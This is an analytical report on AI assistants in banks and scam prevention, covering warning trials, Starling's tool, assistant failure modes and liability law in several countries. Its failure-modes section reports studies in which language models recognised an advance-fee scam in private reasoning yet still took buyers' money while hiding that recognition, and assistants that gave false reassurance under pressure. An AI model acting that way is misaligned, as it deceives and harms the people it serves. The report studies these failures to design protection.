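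At the request for financial information, average suspicion was 5.23 without help, 6.00 with the single warning and 6.27 with the predictions. At the final stage, the scores were 4.43, 5.63 and 5.73. Kim and colleagues conclude that the predictions worked better than a single warning, which had no significant effect over the call as a whole. But the single-warning group saw its warning only at the fourth stage, and from then on its scores were almost as high as those of the group given predictions. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for giving customers some help than for giving them predictions in particular.

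The study also measured suspicion rather than payments. Participants knew from the start that the call might be fake, had no money at stake, and faced no fraudster who could talk them out of the warning. Kim and colleagues note that a real fraudster can answer a warning about fake prosecutors with more legal threats and forged court documents.

The best-known evidence that AI can change firmly held beliefs comes from research on conspiracy theories rather than fraud. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A language model then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

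That result is encouraging for some scams. Someone who has come to trust a fake investment platform over several weeks might give her reasons honestly, and an assistant could answer them one by one. For example, it could explain that a fraudster can show any profit on a website he controls. She may also be under no pressure to pay immediately.

It applies much less well to the customer with £12,000. She has not told the assistant what she really believes, so it would be arguing about a builder instead. She is frightened and in a hurry, and she can read each message aloud to a man who has an answer ready. If he has told her that criminals have infiltrated the bank, a warning from the bank may seem to confirm his story. Even a 20 per cent fall in her confidence might not stop her.

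Predicting what the caller will say next may still be worth trying, because the customer can check the prediction herself. The assistant could write, "If someone is on the phone with you, he may tell you to ignore this message or not to hang up." If he does, the warning becomes more credible than a general statement about fraud. Staff do something similar when they describe the scam before the customer has admitted to it. A wrong prediction could make the warning less credible and help the fraudster, so the assistant should predict only what such callers very often say.

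The assistant can also protect the customer for a while without persuading her, by leaving her limit unchanged until staff call. Until better trials exist, a bank has more reason to rely on its assistant to gain time than to change her mind.

### Starling's Scam Intelligence

The UK bank Starling put these ideas into practice in October 2025, when it released the first version of its tool. Customers could upload pictures of an item and its advert from an online marketplace, and the tool checked them for signs of fraud and gave advice within seconds, according to Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK-first AI tool to combat scams* (2025).

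In June 2026 the bank added a broader version to Starling Assistant, which runs on Google's Gemini model. Starling Bank's *New AI feature detects romance scammers, investment heists and deepfake phishing attempts* (2026) lists more than 10 types of scam that the new version can detect, and gives the example of a customer whose new partner has asked for £3,000 for a plane ticket. The assistant asks where they met, how long they have been together and why the partner can't pay. It then tells the customer whether this is likely to be a scam and suggests a call with the support team.

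These are good questions, similar to the ones trained staff ask. But the customer has to opt in to the assistant and then tell it the truth about the payment. A romance scam victim with doubts might do that, but a customer with a cover story probably would not. In Starling's example, the assistant also only suggests a call, so a customer who declines would need some other protection, such as a hold triggered by the bank's payment checks.

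Starling says that Scam Intelligence increased the rate at which customers cancelled marketplace payments by 300 per cent. The figure is for the 2025 marketplace tool, not the newer one for romance and investment scams, and The Independent reports that it came from the testing phase. A 300 per cent increase means that the rate quadrupled, but Starling's announcement does not give the starting rate. An increase from 1 to 4 per cent of payments would mean far fewer extra cancellations than one from 10 to 40 per cent. The figure also does not show how many of the cancelled purchases were scams.

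Even so, this figure is more relevant in one respect than the suspicion scores from the Korean trial, because it measures an action, cancelling a payment. Starling could make it much more informative by publishing the number of customers involved, the results for a comparison group and the share of cancelled payments that later proved to be fraudulent.

### How assistants fail

An assistant can accept a cover story without judging it to be true. When the customer mentions building work, the assistant stores "purpose: building work" in its summary and bases every later question on it. It may ask sensible questions about the roof but never ask who is on the phone. Recording "customer says building work, no evidence yet" instead would help, because it leaves the assistant a reason to check.

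An assistant may also give false reassurance, such as saying that J. Carter "looks fine" when it has only checked the name. This is more likely when the customer asks directly, and more likely still under pressure. She may write that rain is coming through the ceiling, that the builder will leave at four and that the bank is treating her like a child, all of which could be true. The results in *Fraud-R1* suggest that some models give way as a story becomes more detailed and urgent. Yang and colleagues also count it as a failure if a model is still asking for more details after the fourth message. A bank's assistant should therefore ask questions only up to a point, then hand the customer over to staff.

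The hardest failure to fix may be that the assistant recognises the scam and completes the task anyway. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested whether language models would run an advance-fee scam while playing a seller on an online marketplace. The models recognised the scam in 472 conversations but still took the buyer's money in 133 of them. In 130 of those 133, the model identified the scam only in its private reasoning, so the buyer never learned of it.

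One model reasoned that the arrangement seemed legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although it was only playing a part. Others treated the fictional setting as permission. Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations, while Qwen, DeepSeek and three others acted out the scam as written.

Among the models that went along with the scam, the buyer paid less often when the seller had recognised it, in 48 per cent of conversations against 85 per cent where the seller's reasoning showed no sign of recognition. A bank's assistant is not playing a fraudster, so these rates are a poor guide to how often it would fail. But it too has a task, such as raising a limit, and it could note the warning signs in its reasoning and still carry out the task. A more capable model would not necessarily solve this. The bank can reduce the risk by adding a separate check that can block the limit change, so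 that the customer's safety does not depend on the assistant acting on its own suspicions.

Safety filters can also stop an assistant from assessing a scam. In the tests reported in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a commercial service running GPT-5 rejected 6,149 of 175,430 scam messages, or 3.5 per cent, because of "inappropriate content" such as profanity. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026), which tested 100 calls, found that filters also blocked recordings containing swearing, intimidation or people posing as police, all of which are common in real scams. A customer who pasted a caller's threats into the chat could therefore get an error message instead of help. The bank should treat a message blocked in this way as a reason for an immediate handover.

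The evidence for these failures comes from experiments, not reported incidents at banks. Banks hold the chat records, so the public would normally learn of a real case only through a complaint, a lawsuit or regulatory action.

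## Duties in the European Union, Australia, Singapore and the United States

If a bank's assistant recognised a scam and raised the customer's limit anyway, the cost to the bank would depend heavily on where she lived. In the UK, the bank usually has to refund her regardless of how it handled the conversation. Elsewhere, a refund tends to depend on the type of scam or on what the bank did wrong, and in the United States she often has no right to one.

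### The EU's duty to stop a suspicious payment

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation is not law yet. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, according to Berryman (2026) in *Two EU sites, two clocks*. A committee of the European Parliament approved the text on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Most of the Regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so autumn 2028 at the earliest.

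Until then, customers will probably continue to bear most of the losses. In Ireland, they bore €84m of the €112.7m in payment fraud losses that providers recorded in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the agreed text, though the final version may number its articles differently. Article 83 requires the sending bank to check every payment for signs of fraud before sending it, and the receiving bank to do the same before releasing the money. If the sending bank cannot show the customer that both checks took place, it must refund her.

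Article 65 goes further and requires a sending bank to suspend a payment when it has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud. UK banks are allowed to delay payments but don't have to. If the bank pays anyway, the customer bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently, and the bank has to prove that it complied. Article 65 has no exception for gross negligence, so a careless customer would still get her money back. A victim who tells the bank a cover story to protect her savings is not trying to cheat anyone, though a bank might argue that the lie counts as fraud.

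Article 65 lets a bank base its suspicion on "any other relevant information available" as well as on its payment monitoring. Those words are probably the most important in the article for a bank with an assistant, because a chat with the customer would presumably count. Suppose the customer with £12,000 lives in Dublin and is sending the same sum in euros. If she tells the assistant that the bank's security team gave her the account details, and the bank sends the money, it will probably have to refund her in full. The bank could hardly argue that it lacked the information on the grounds that only its software had read her message.

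The Regulation could discourage banks from asking questions. Neither an unusual payment nor a failed name check is enough by itself to justify suspicion under the Regulation, so a bank whose assistant asked nothing might never learn the fact that would have made it liable. The incentive not to ask is stronger in romance and investment scams, for which the Regulation gives no automatic refund, than in scams where the bank would have to refund the customer anyway.

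The Regulation is also unclear about how a bank may use the chat. Article 83 limits the data that payment monitoring can process to a fixed list, which includes the account's history, the device and the payee but does not mention conversations. A bank might argue that a chat falls under "information on the payer". Otherwise, it may have to keep the customer's messages out of its monitoring model, even though Article 65 allows it to act on them.

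For an ordinary transfer, the bank has until the end of the next business day to contact the customer and decide. But an instant transfer in euros must arrive within ten seconds, so the bank has to decide without asking her anything. A conversation about a higher transfer limit may then be its only chance to question her.

Article 51 would give the bank more time in the £12,000 case. When a customer raises her spending limit remotely, the new limit takes effect after four hours by default. If she asked at 3pm, the caller would have to keep her convinced until 7pm. She can shorten the delay or switch it off, but that change is also subject to the delay. The rule should work best against scams that depend on panic. It would do little to stop a romance fraudster who has spent months deceiving his victim, and it would not help a customer who had already switched off the delay.

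Under Article 84, banks must also give annual fraud training to employees who design, maintain or offer payment services. That should include the people who design an assistant that can change limits.

### EU refunds and the right to a person

Article 59 entitles consumers to a refund when a fraudster impersonates their own bank through "communication channels attributed to" it, such as its phone number, email address or website. The customer must tell the bank and the police without undue delay. The bank then has 15 business days to refund her in full or justify its refusal. It can refuse if it proves that she committed fraud or was grossly negligent, but it must first invite her to explain what happened.

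In the £12,000 case, the result may depend on what the customer's phone displayed. If the call appeared to come from the bank's number, Article 59 should apply. If the caller rang from an unknown mobile and said he worked for the bank, the bank could argue that he had not used one of its channels. If he posed as a police officer, she would have no claim under Article 59, though she could still rely on the duty to suspend suspicious payments.

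The scope is deliberately narrow. The Regulation's introductory text says that refunding every fraudulent payment would be disproportionate and very costly for banks, and might make customers less vigilant. It also suggests considering whether the bank gave "clear, specific and bespoke warnings" when judging if a customer was grossly negligent. An assistant's warning could therefore help the bank defend a claim, much as it could in the UK.

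The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* lists access to human support, and not only to chatbots, among the gains for customers. But Article 53 gives this right only to customers who report a lost, stolen or misused payment instrument, such as a card, or who want the bank to unblock one. Banks must provide this help for free, but only during business hours.

A customer whose card the bank has blocked by mistake could therefore insist on speaking to a person, but a scam victim asking for a higher limit could not. Once the bank suspends her payment, it must give her a way to contact it at all times, but Article 65 does not require a human to answer. A bank could comply with the rules on human support and still give her only the assistant to talk to until the money was gone.

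A separate EU directive on financial contracts made at a distance has applied since 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). Where a firm uses a chatbot, customers can ask for a person to help them understand what a contract would mean for their finances. Lexgo's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* explains that this right applies before the contract is made and, where justified, afterwards. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* describes the Irish version as a right to speak to a human instead of an AI chatbot. The right could help a victim whom a fraudster has told to take out a loan, provided she asks for a person. It probably does little for someone paying from an existing account.

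### Australia and "reasonable steps"

Australia's Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act in February 2025. The Australian National Audit Office cites reported scam losses of at least A$2.03bn in 2024. The Act covers banks and also the telecoms companies and digital platforms through which fraudsters first contact their victims.

The Act is in force, but banks do not yet have to meet its main duties. The government's designation of the three sectors took effect on 23 May 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). Most duties start on 31 March 2027 and the rest are expected to start by the end of 2027, according to *Scams Prevention Framework* by ASIC, the Australian financial markets regulator.

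Besides governance requirements, the Act creates five duties. The table shows what each might mean if the customer with £12,000 banked in Sydney.

| Duty | What it could require of the bank |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Design the assistant so that it does not raise limits for coached customers without a check |
| Detect | Use her messages and payment data to identify the scam while there is still time to stop it |
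| Disrupt | Hold the payment, or leave the limit unchanged, once there are reasonable grounds for suspicion |
| Respond | Give her an easy way to report the scam and complain |
| Report | Pass useful information, such as the mule's account details, to the regulator |

The first three duties require "reasonable steps". What is reasonable depends on the bank's size, its services, its customers, the scam risks it faces and whether it has followed its sector's code. A large bank whose assistant can change payment limits would therefore have to do more than a small one whose chatbot only gives branch opening hours. Following the code helps the bank's case, but it is only one factor.

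The Australian Act also protects a bank from civil liability if it disrupts suspicious activity for up to 28 days while it investigates, provided it acts in good faith and proportionately. If the activity turns out to be legitimate, the bank must promptly reverse the disruption. An Australian bank therefore has less reason to worry about false alarms than a UK bank, which can delay a payment for up to four business days and must cover the interest and charges the delay causes.

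For the most serious breaches, the maximum penalty is the highest of 159,745 penalty units (about A$52.7m when the Act passed), three times the benefit the firm gained, or 30 per cent of its turnover during the breach. The penalty goes to the state. A victim has to seek compensation through the bank's complaints process, an external dispute scheme or the courts, as the Australian Treasury (2026) explains.

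The Australian Financial Complaints Authority will handle external complaints against all three sectors. That should help a victim who does not know whether the bank, the phone company or a social media platform failed her. But if all of them took reasonable steps, she gets nothing under the framework. The government has proposed automatic compensation for losses under A$3,000, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026). A £12,000 loss would be far above that limit.

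Australia's sector codes should make "reasonable steps" more precise. The government published drafts on 28 May and took comments until 25 June, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Developing the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). ASIC says the codes are still being developed. The draft code for banks includes name checks and targeted warnings before high-risk payments, and banks already meet many of its requirements, according to the Australian Banking Association's *Banks welcome draft scams codes progress*.

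If the final code requires little more than a targeted warning, an assistant could comply by giving a warning that addresses only the cover story. The bank might still breach its wider duty to take reasonable steps.

### Singapore's order of liability

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has applied since 16 December 2024. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates banks, runs it with the telecoms regulator. It covers phishing scams in which a customer enters her login details on a fake website and a fraudster uses them to take her money. It does not cover payments she makes herself, so the customer with £12,000 would have no claim under it.

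In Singapore, a bank must block high-risk actions, such as adding a payee or raising a payment limit, for 12 hours after a customer activates a digital security token on a new device. It must also send real-time alerts, run a 24-hour reporting line, and give customers a "kill switch" to freeze their accounts. If suspicious transfers are rapidly emptying an account with at least S$50,000 in it, the bank must block or hold them.

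The framework then allocates the whole loss in a fixed order:

1. If the bank broke one of its duties, the bank pays.
2. If the bank complied but the phone company broke one of its own duties, such as filtering out texts with malicious links, the phone company pays.
3. If both complied, the customer bears the loss.

In Singapore, if a phishing victim loses S$10,000 and both the bank and the phone company failed in their duties, the bank pays the full loss and the phone company pays nothing. The loss is never split, which makes claims simpler, but a small lapse by the bank can cost it as much as a serious one.

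An assistant could easily cause such a lapse. If it raised a customer's limit at her request six hours after she had activated a token on a new phone, it would break the 12-hour rule. The bank can prevent this with a fixed control that the assistant cannot override. A fixed control for "reasonable steps" would be much harder to write.

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025 deals with customers who refuse to believe they are being scammed. Since 1 July 2025, the police have been able to order banks to restrict a customer's account if the police reasonably believe she will send money to a scammer. The power is a last resort for when persuasion has failed. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for a total of about six months. The customer can ask for access to money for legitimate needs such as living expenses, and can appeal to the Commissioner of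 Police.

With such a power, the police officer who visited the Philipps before they sent £700,000 could have sought an order instead of relying on a warning they did not believe. The drawback is that the state can take control of an adult's money because it thinks she is making a mistake. If the police are wrong, she could spend weeks asking for permission to use her own savings.

The bank's assistant cannot make this decision, but its chats with the customer could supply some of the evidence. If a customer writes that the police are "in on it" and that she will pay from another bank tomorrow, staff have good reason to call the police. The Act does not entitle her to a refund if nobody intervenes in time.

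### The United States

Regulation E, the main federal rule on electronic payments, protects American consumers against unauthorised transfers. It defines these as transfers that someone other than the consumer starts without her authority. If a fraudster tricks her into revealing her password and sends the money himself, the transfer is unauthorised. If he persuades her to send the money herself, the transfer usually doesn't count as unauthorised, and she has no right to a refund under the Regulation.

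Thoelcke (2026), in *Banks Say You Authorized It*, describes a $10,000 safe account scam in which the customer can lose all of the money. If her debit card were stolen and she reported it within two business days, her liability would normally be capped at $50. Thoelcke also notes that no rules yet settle who pays when an AI agent makes a mistake with a customer's money.

Regulation E does not require a bank to question a customer before she makes a payment, so a bank would not breach it if its assistant raised the limit without questioning her. Many states let banks intervene, mainly to protect older people. In Texas, a bank employee who has cause to believe that someone is financially exploiting a customer aged 65 or over must tell the bank, which must investigate and report it to the state. The bank may then hold the transaction for ten business days, or longer if an agency asks. If the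 bank acts in good faith and with reasonable care, the law protects it from liability whether or not it imposes a hold.

The 68-year-old customer in the example would be old enough for protection under the Texas law, but a 60-year-old would qualify only if she had a disability. The law refers to what an employee has cause to believe, and an assistant is not an employee. To use the power, a bank would need a member of staff to read the chat. Otherwise, the bank could have every warning sign in writing without any employee knowing enough to be required to report it.

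A lawsuit against PNC may test whether a bank can owe its customer more than these laws require. Jeffrey Maas, 76, lost $390,000 in a scam involving gold coins and a fake bill for Norton antivirus software, according to Place (2026) in *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?*. PNC argues that it had no obligation to step in, but a state judge has allowed the case to continue.

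Maas has not yet proved that PNC did anything wrong. Mrs Philipp's claim against Barclays also survived an attempt to end it early, but its main argument still failed. Even a win for Maas would not bind courts in other states.

Maas's complaint concerns warning signs that employees allegedly missed in person. If he succeeds on that basis, other victims could make the same argument about signs missed in a chat with an AI assistant, and the transcript might make their claims easier to prove. If courts accepted PNC's position, American banks would have little legal reason to make their assistants ask customers anything.

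### Refunding victims or taking steps to protect them

A refund duty gives the bank a reason to keep improving its scam prevention. Suppose a bank could stop ten £12,000 scams a year by spending £50,000 to have its assistant ask two more questions. Under the UK rules, it would save its half of ten refunds, or £59,500, so the questions would pay for themselves even if no regulator required them. A bank that only had to take reasonable steps, and was already doing so, would save nothing on refunds.

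A duty to take steps against scams is better than a duty to refund at separating good conduct from bad, which the UK leaves to the Consumer Duty. It can also protect more people, because lawmakers don't have to decide in advance which scams deserve a refund. But the customer may have to wait for an investigation, and she gets nothing if the bank behaved well.

The EU combines the two approaches. A bank must refund a customer deceived by someone impersonating the bank, and it is fully liable if it ignores a justified suspicion of fraud. These rules protect the customer with £12,000 better than a conduct duty alone, but less than the UK's rules would if the caller posed as a police officer and she gave the bank no reason to suspect him.

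The table applies if she is an ordinary customer who was not grossly negligent and her UK bank deducts the full £100 excess. For the duty to take steps, it is based on a law like Australia's, under which she must show that the bank's failure caused her loss.

| | Duty to refund | Duty to take steps |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the claim | Whether the scam is a type the rules cover | Whether the bank fell short, and whether that caused the loss |
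| Who bears the loss if the bank did everything right | Mainly the banks | The customer |
| What the bank gains from a better assistant | Fewer refunds | A stronger defence and less risk of a penalty |
| The assistant asks good questions, but she hides the caller and pays £12,000 | She gets £11,900 | She probably gets nothing |
| She mentions the "security team", and the assistant raises her limit anyway | She gets £11,900 | She could get up to £12,000 |
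| The assistant raises her limit without asking anything, but she would have lied convincingly | She gets £11,900 | She may get nothing, though the regulator could still penalise the bank |

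## Whether an assistant should be held to the standard of a human teller

When a claim depends on whether the bank took reasonable care, whoever decides it must choose what to compare the bank's assistant with. In the UK, this comparison matters most for payments the refund rules don't cover, and when the FCA or the Ombudsman examines how a bank handled a conversation.

### Four possible standards

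Each of these standards asks a different question about the £12,000 request:

1. **The competent teller.** Did the assistant handle the request as well as a trained teller of average ability? It would have to ask open questions before raising the limit, treat "building work" as unproven, and hand over if the answers did not fit.
2. **The reasonable bank.** Did the bank take reasonable care, judged as a single system of software, data and staff? It would have to make sure that its fraud score, and anything it knew about J. Carter's account, could affect the outcome. The assistant might be free to raise the limit if a reliable check came later.
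3. **The best available technology.** Did the bank protect her as well as the best existing system could have? It might need a signal from her mobile network that she was on a call.
4. **Liability without fault.** Did she lose money to a scam? If so, the bank pays, however good its assistant was.

The table shows where they diverge.

| What happens | Competent teller | Reasonable bank | Best technology | Without fault |
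|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks good questions, she lies convincingly and the money goes | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable if a better system would have stopped it | Liable |
| The fraud team knows that J. Carter is a mule, the assistant cannot see this, and the money goes | Probably not liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| The assistant raises the limit without a question, but staff ring her and stop the payment | Falls short, though she lost nothing | Probably meets the standard | Depends on the later check | Nothing to pay |

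UK rules already use two of these standards. The reimbursement requirement comes close to liability without fault, capped at £85,000. The Consumer Duty requires the bank as a whole to act as a prudent firm would.

### How negligence law sets a standard

Negligence law generally sets the standard of care by the task, whoever performs it. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), Eric Nettleship was teaching a friend, Lavinia Weston, to drive when she lost control of the car and he broke his kneecap. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, although she was a beginner doing her best. By the same reasoning, a bank that gives software a teller's job could not excuse poor performance by saying the software was new to the job.

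Telling the customer that she is dealing with software may not help the bank much. Nettleship knew that Mrs Weston was a learner, but the court still held her to the standard of a competent driver. The High Court of Australia once made an exception for passengers who supervised a driver they knew to be unskilled, but abandoned it in 2008. A notice that the assistant may make mistakes could affect whether a customer should have relied on a particular answer, but it would not obviously lower the standard of care.

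In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that a hospital trust owed a patient a duty not to mislead him, whether the information came from a doctor or a receptionist. Michael Darnley had gone to hospital with a head injury, and a receptionist told him he would wait up to four or five hours. In fact, a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes, collapsed at home and suffered permanent brain damage. The court expected the receptionist to take the care of an averagely competent and well-informed person in that role, but not to give medical advice.

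The right comparison for an assistant depends on the job the bank has given it. An assistant that only answers questions about the app is like a medical receptionist, who must not mislead patients but does not have to diagnose them. One that can raise a payment limit does part of a teller's job. Wong's *Chatbots duty of care* would also consider how the provider describes the product, since a company that markets an "intelligent assistant" may be promising the service of a human secretary.

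*Darnley* concerned physical injury, and courts are more cautious about financial loss. According to 3VB's *Banks' duties when providing advice and information* (2024), a bank has no general duty to advise its customers but must use reasonable care and skill if it does. After *Philipp*, *Darnley* helps to show how careful an assistant's answers should be, but it does not oblige a bank to question a customer about her own payment.

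When judging skilled work, courts compare the defendant with others in the same profession. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support the treatment. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho* (1997) that this opinion must have a logical basis.

If a court applied that test to an assistant, the outcome would depend largely on which profession it used for comparison. The bank might choose other designers of banking chatbots and show that most of their products raise limits without asking questions. The customer would prefer trained fraud staff, who would have asked how she found the builder. Even if the court accepted the bank's comparison, *Bolitho* would let it reject a common practice that made no sense. Raising limits without questions could be such a practice, because banks know that scam victims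 often need a higher limit.

### The Taskforce's statement and the Law Commission's paper

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on liability for AI harms, by Matthew Lavy and colleagues, concludes that existing English law can deal with most of these cases. The statement describes the law as it stands, and Lavy said he and his colleagues "deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be," according to the Law Gazette.

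One of the statement's conclusions creates a difference between tellers and assistants. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence, so it has to pay even if it did nothing wrong itself. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. If a teller carelessly tells a customer that a caller works for the bank, the bank is liable for the teller's mistake. If the assistant tells her the same thing, she has to show that the bank itself was careless or that the answer counts as the bank's own statement.

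For false statements, the standards for an assistant and a human teller probably differ little, since a bank that presents its assistant as speaking for it will generally be liable for the assistant's careless statements. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, a firm that deploys AI is liable for what the system does autonomously unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. That depends on what the system can do, how autonomous it is and how closely the firm should have supervised it. A bank would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a customer coached by a fraudster asking its assistant for a higher limit.

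The final statement also covers "non-delegable" duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. An organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm its AI causes, even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI's use, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). *Philipp* makes it unlikely that a bank has such a duty to protect customers from scams.

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms, sees more room for "liability gaps", in which AI causes harm and nobody is liable. Its *AI and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a cleaning robot that injures an infant. The makers had tested it rigorously, and it had never hurt anyone before. Some injury to a child was still foreseeable, because with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". But if the makers had taken all reasonable precautions, they may not have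 breached any duty, and the child's family would get nothing.

A bank could make the same argument about a well-tested assistant that inexplicably told one customer her payee was safe. The Law Commission points out that a gap in liability is not necessarily a fault in the law, since people also cause harm for which nobody is liable. It also warns that a victim may need expensive expert evidence to show why a system behaved as it did, and that the technical details may be trade secrets. A bank customer would at least have the transcript, whereas in *Darnley* neither of the two receptionists on duty could remember the conversation.

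Liability without fault would probably require legal reform, and the paper proposes none. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but it is unlikely to cover an assistant that is purely software. The Law Commission plans to review the Act.

### Abbott's "reasonable computer"

The American debate starts from a different position. Ryan Abbott, a law professor whom the Taskforce's drafters consulted, argues in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that US law discourages safer machines, because suppliers are strictly liable for injuries their machines cause, while people who cause the same injuries are liable only if they were negligent. He proposes changing the law in stages.

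Abbott argues that if a supplier can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, a court should judge the machine's conduct as it would a person's. The supplier would still pay any damages. Later, when machines are safer than people and practical to use, courts should judge people against the machines. Abbott imagines a driver going 40 miles an hour who sees a child 150 feet ahead and can't stop in time. If an automated car would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver would be liable, however good their reactions were.

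Abbott would not apply the computer standard if no suitable machine existed, the defendant could not get one, it cost too much, or there was an overriding reason to use a person, such as a regulation. Abbott accepts that the standard makes people liable even when they do their best. But the law already treats below-average drivers that way, and it makes no difference to the victim whether a person or a computer was driving.

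In the early stage of this argument, a bank's assistant is held to the standard of a competent teller. In the later stage, the standard is the best technology, so the bank could be liable if a teller missed a scam that an assistant would have caught. The Taskforce's statement supports this to a small extent, since under it a professional may be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have.

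Not everyone accepts that the law needs to change. Abbott cites F. Patrick Hubbard, who argued in 2014 that the existing American rules struck an appropriate balance between innovation and liability. The case for changing the law is also weaker for UK banks, because their assistants probably face no strict product liability that a court could relax, and the refund rules treat branch and app payments alike. No one has yet shown that assistants protect customers better than trained staff do.

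The larger difficulty is measuring safety, because there is no single measure like the stopping distance used to compare brakes. A bank that stopped every payment would prevent every scam but be useless, so any comparison has to count the honest payments delayed. It also has to allow for customers who hear an excellent warning and pay anyway.

Stewarts' *Artificial intelligence, bank oversight and the Quincecare duty* argues that the standard of care should not rise simply because better technology is available. Stewarts is a law firm that litigates against banks, so it has little commercial reason to take this view. But the firm thinks that once a bank uses AI to monitor payments, anything the system detects should count as evidence of what the bank knew.

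### The case for equal treatment

A customer should not lose protection because she used the app. With fewer branches open, she may have had little choice. If branch staff would have taken her into a private room to ask about a payment, it is hard to see why the app should let the same payment through unquestioned when she is at home, where a fraudster can coach her by phone without anyone noticing.

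Holding the assistant to the same standard as a teller also removes a bad incentive. Replacing staff with software saves a bank money, and a lower standard would let it save more by protecting customers less. Customers would bear the extra risk, even though the bank chooses the software and decides what it can do.

An assistant can protect a customer as well as a teller can, but by different means. It cannot offer a private room, but it can leave the payment limit unchanged and arrange a call. Telephone staff may be a fairer comparison, since they cannot see the customer either.

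Some customers use the app to avoid a teller's questions. That preference is reasonable for a £200 payment to a familiar payee, and a good teller wouldn't ask much about one either. But it doesn't justify holding the assistant to a lower standard when a customer sends £12,000 to a new payee.

### The case for a higher standard

The assistant could have more information than any teller, including years of payments, earlier chats and a live fraud score, but the bank decides what it can see. A standard based only on what the assistant could see would reward a bank for withholding the fraud score, so the fair test is what the bank knew and could reasonably have used. This test supports judging the bank as a whole, but it does not require the bank to have the best technology on the market.

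An assistant doesn't get tired or face a queue. The UK Supreme Court said in *Darnley* that the enormous pressure on emergency departments could weigh heavily in deciding whether a hospital had been negligent. A busy branch might deserve similar allowance, but an assistant can ask its questions just as carefully at 3am. The bank could still cite pressure on its staff if its fraud team was understaffed when the assistant handed over the case.

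The best reason to hold an assistant to a higher standard than a teller is that it can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. Courts weigh the cost of a precaution against the likelihood and seriousness of the harm it would prevent. Suppose a flaw in questioning causes one in 50 scam victims to lose £12,000 they would otherwise have kept. For a teller who serves five victims a year, the average annual loss would be £1,200. For an assistant that serves 5,000, it would be £1.2m. It would clearly be reasonable to spend £100,000 correcting the flaw in the assistant, though spending that much on one teller would be absurd.

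The error may also mislead the bank's staff. The Law Commission describes "automation bias", in which people trust an automated system so much that they give too little weight to other information. An employee who sees a payment marked as low risk by the assistant may ask fewer questions.

These arguments justify more testing and faster correction than a bank would owe for any one teller, but they do not show that the assistant should get every conversation right.

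### The case for a lower or different standard

An assistant can't see that a customer is frightened or has a phone at her ear, but negligence law rarely excuses people for taking on a task they cannot do safely. Abbott cites a Minnesota case in which a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing ran over a seven-year-old boy. The driver was liable because a reasonable driver could have stopped. If an assistant cannot tell when someone is coaching a customer, the bank should not let it raise large limits on its own.

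The risk of false alarms is a better argument against a very high standard. The refund rules already give a bank a reason to stop too many payments, because delaying a payment costs it little and most flagged payments are legitimate. A standard based on the best technology would strengthen that incentive unless it also counted false alarms as failures.

Banks can also point out that tellers often fail, and the competent teller standard allows for this by asking only for a reasonable attempt. Georgina lost more than £100,000 after branch staff had warned her, and it would be unfair to expect software to persuade every customer whom experienced staff could not. The assistant should be compared with trained staff, since a bank could otherwise lower the standard by neglecting to train its tellers.

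The customer's lies do not justify a lower standard either. If she is partly to blame, a court can reduce her damages for contributory negligence, which the Taskforce's statement accepts as a partial defence in AI cases. Mishcon de Reya gives the example of someone who follows an AI-planned driving route they know is dangerous. Enyo Law adds that courts are less likely to blame a private user than a business.

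On balance, the best general standard is what a reasonable bank would do, and whenever the assistant does a teller's work, it should do at least as well as a competent teller. The bank then has to use what it knows to guide the assistant, and it cannot excuse a careless chat because another check might have caught the scam.

### The customer's right to decide for herself

A bank could meet a high standard of protection and still treat its customer badly. Adults are entitled to make unwise decisions with their money. A customer may lend £12,000 to an unreliable nephew, or pay a roofer twice what the job is worth, and her bank should not stop her just because it disapproves.

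A bank that respects its customer's choice should tell her what it suspects and why. Medical law places a similar duty on doctors. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a doctor had not told a pregnant woman with diabetes about a serious risk of vaginal birth, partly because women who knew of it tended to ask for a caesarean. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks, so that patients can decide for themselves.

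Deception changes the answer because the customer is not doing what she means to do. The customer with £12,000 wants to keep her savings safe, but the payment would hand them to a thief. *Philipp* treats her order as valid, but a valid order is not necessarily an informed choice. Briefly delaying the payment to tell her the truth does her little harm and gives her a chance to protect her savings.

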